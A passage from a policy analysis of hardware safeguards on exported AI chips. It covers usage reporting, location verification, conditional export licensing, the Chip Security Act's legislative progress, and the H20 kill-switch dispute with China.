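A chip could also count its operations, the traffic on its links and the hours it runs, then sign the totals for the manufacturer, an auditor or BIS to check. A missing or inconsistent report would lead to questions but wouldn't stop the chip.

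These counts could reveal an unlocked chip. A chip locked at a TPP of 2,300 can do at most about 288 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so one that averages 500 trillion for an hour must be unlocked. The counts could also be evidence that chips had joined a cluster. If 3,000 chips show the same pattern of arithmetic and link traffic for 40 days, they are probably training one model.

The counts would not show who the customer was. Avellar and Grunewald propose separate audits of how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer, and rate them as moderately effective. The two methods would work better together. If the chips' signed totals were much higher than the work in the operator's billing records, an auditor would know that a customer was missing from those records.

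### What existing chips can do

Location checks are the closest to general use. Avellar and Grunewald include them among measures that would take about a year to implement, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives two to four years. The shorter estimate now looks more realistic for a basic version, since Nvidia's tool already uses communication delays to estimate a chip's location. A version that could withstand a determined government might take longer.

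Existing chips can also check firmware signatures and produce some usage data, although the data center's computers usually collect the data and could alter it. Expiring licenses and cluster limits need secure counters, protected storage and links that verify the connected chips, and Burga says some of these mechanisms may take years of research. One ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would put a secure processor alongside the accelerator to enforce agreed rules. If it worked well, location would matter less because the rules would apply wherever the chip was.

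A software update for chips that are already abroad also depends on the operator to install it. Honest operators will, but someone with smuggled chips has good reason not to, unless the chips need the update for something else.

### Lighter licensing for chips with safeguards

Under conditional export controls, a chip with approved safeguards would face fewer restrictions than an otherwise identical chip without them. Manufacturers would then have a commercial reason to develop safeguards, and BIS would not have to specify every technical detail in advance.

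Burga designed his version around the Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance of about 1,700 H100s for each eligible buyer. He would have cut this to about 200 in countries with a high risk of smuggling, unless BIS had certified the chips as "High Security". For certification, a manufacturer would have to show that it could regularly verify the chips' location, or that the chips became much less useful for prohibited work such as training dangerous models. The safeguards would also have to resist tampering, and BIS could revoke the certificate if the safeguards failed.

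BIS had already used the idea in the Diffusion Rule's program for approved data centers, which required companies to be able to show that their chips had stayed in the intended country. It could do the same with its new license requirements. For example, certified chips might go to Malaysia after a short notice period, while other chips waited for a full license review.

Burga argues that his plan carries little security risk because it only tightens the rules for uncertified chips, so the United States would be no worse off than before if attackers defeated the safeguards. That was true under the rules he was writing about. In the Malaysian example, however, certification would relax an existing license requirement, so the United States could end up worse off if someone broke the safeguards, and BIS could not recall the certified chips. Burga would not relax the rules for China or Russia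 at all, because he thinks their governments could defeat the safeguards.

### The Chip Security Act

The *Chip Security Act*, introduced in May 2025 by Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, would make BIS require checks on exported AI chips. The original bill suggested that such checks could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" (Rep. Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on March 26, 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

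Huizenga then offered the text as an addition to the House's annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-center chips and computers under 3A090, 4A090 and related entries. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to an arms-embargoed country. It could be a periodic audit, a statement from a US company that controls the chips, a delay-based location check, or another method that Commerce accepts, and it would not have to be in the chip itself.

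The June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a limit that stops a chip from working in certain places) or physical changes to hardware. But it does not change the department's other powers, so it doesn't clearly forbid such requirements either. Commerce could keep a record of each chip's location and user, and could waive the requirements in limited circumstances if they burden American competitiveness too much.

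The Chip Security Act became weaker as it moved through Congress. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the main deadline grew from 180 days to a year, and that "periodic" inspections need not be random, which gives a dishonest operator time to prepare. The final rule would have included a duty to report failed checks under the March version, but only "may" include one under the June version.

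Another gap is that the locked Malaysian chip falls outside 3A090. The June text also covers "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", which might include the chip, but the designer could argue that a chip with a TPP of 2,300 is neither.

The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would require 10 more BIS employees and $12 million through 2031.

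*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval supporters needed to attach the bill and two others to the final defense package. House Republicans released the package on December 8, and the House could vote within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The package is not yet law. It would give businesses new duties to track their chips, though the June deadlines and exceptions may have changed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Reuters that the package would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make Commerce require licenses for remote access.

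The Senate has separately passed the *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, which would reward whistleblowers who report illegal exports (Sen. Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026).

### Tampering, security and privacy

Someone who has a chip can study it until they find a weakness. Safeguards can still be worthwhile if breaking one chip doesn't help with the next. If all the chips shared one secret, a single successful attack could unlock them all, so Burga's draft rule favors safeguards whose cost to defeat rises with the number of chips. If defeating a safeguard cost $5,000 per chip, a smuggler with 500 H100s would pay $2.5 million to use chips worth $15 million. That would cut the profit but probably wouldn't end the trade.

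In *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location features could make American chips less secure for everyone. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that chips already report their temperature and power use, so reporting location would need little technical change. This reply seems mostly right for a simple location check, because the chip only has to sign a number and the server cannot control it. The objection is much stronger against expiring licenses, because someone who stole or disabled the signing system could leave thousands of lawful customers without working chips for days.

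Privacy also depends on the mechanism. Burga says a delay check locates a chip only to within tens or hundreds of miles and carries no customer data. Usage reports would reveal more, including when a company was training a large model and the model's approximate size. Nvidia would have a conflict of interest if it collected these reports, because many of its customers also buy or design competing chips. It could use the information to set prices or decide who gets scarce hardware. Independent auditors could hold the data instead. Avellar and Grunewald recommend creating a system to accredit them, since none exists for export controls.

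The industry also worries about lost sales, because a foreign buyer may prefer a Chinese chip to an American one that reports its location. Supporters of the bill answer that BIS would otherwise have to choose between broad restrictions and more smuggling. That is a good answer for Malaysia or Singapore, where buyers now need a license and might accept tracking to get one faster. It is less persuasive for countries that can already buy the chips without a license.

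### Kill switches and the H20 dispute

The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, about two weeks after Nvidia said that Washington would let it resume selling the chip. The agency cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features, and claims that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and China does not appear to have published evidence of one. Beijing also had a commercial reason to cast doubt on the H20, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

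Days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He said that a built-in way to disable a chip would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit, and compared it to the Clipper Chip, a failed 1993 US plan to give the government access to encrypted calls. He distinguished kill switches from optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone.

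Fleet Intelligence originally fit that description, but it fits less well now that Nvidia requires some customers to run it. Reporting a chip's location is still very different from turning the chip off. An expiring license is much closer to what Reber opposed, because a customer whose renewal doesn't arrive loses the use of the chip even though nobody sends a shutdown command.

Beijing has continued to object, and in July 2026 it denounced American chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A location requirement could push Chinese companies further toward domestic chips even if it contained no backdoor, because they would have to trust American assurances about firmware they can't fully inspect. Losing those sales matters little to the US government for chips it already wants to keep out of China.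 It matters more for the H200s approved for sale there, and for sales to buyers in other countries who share Beijing's doubts.
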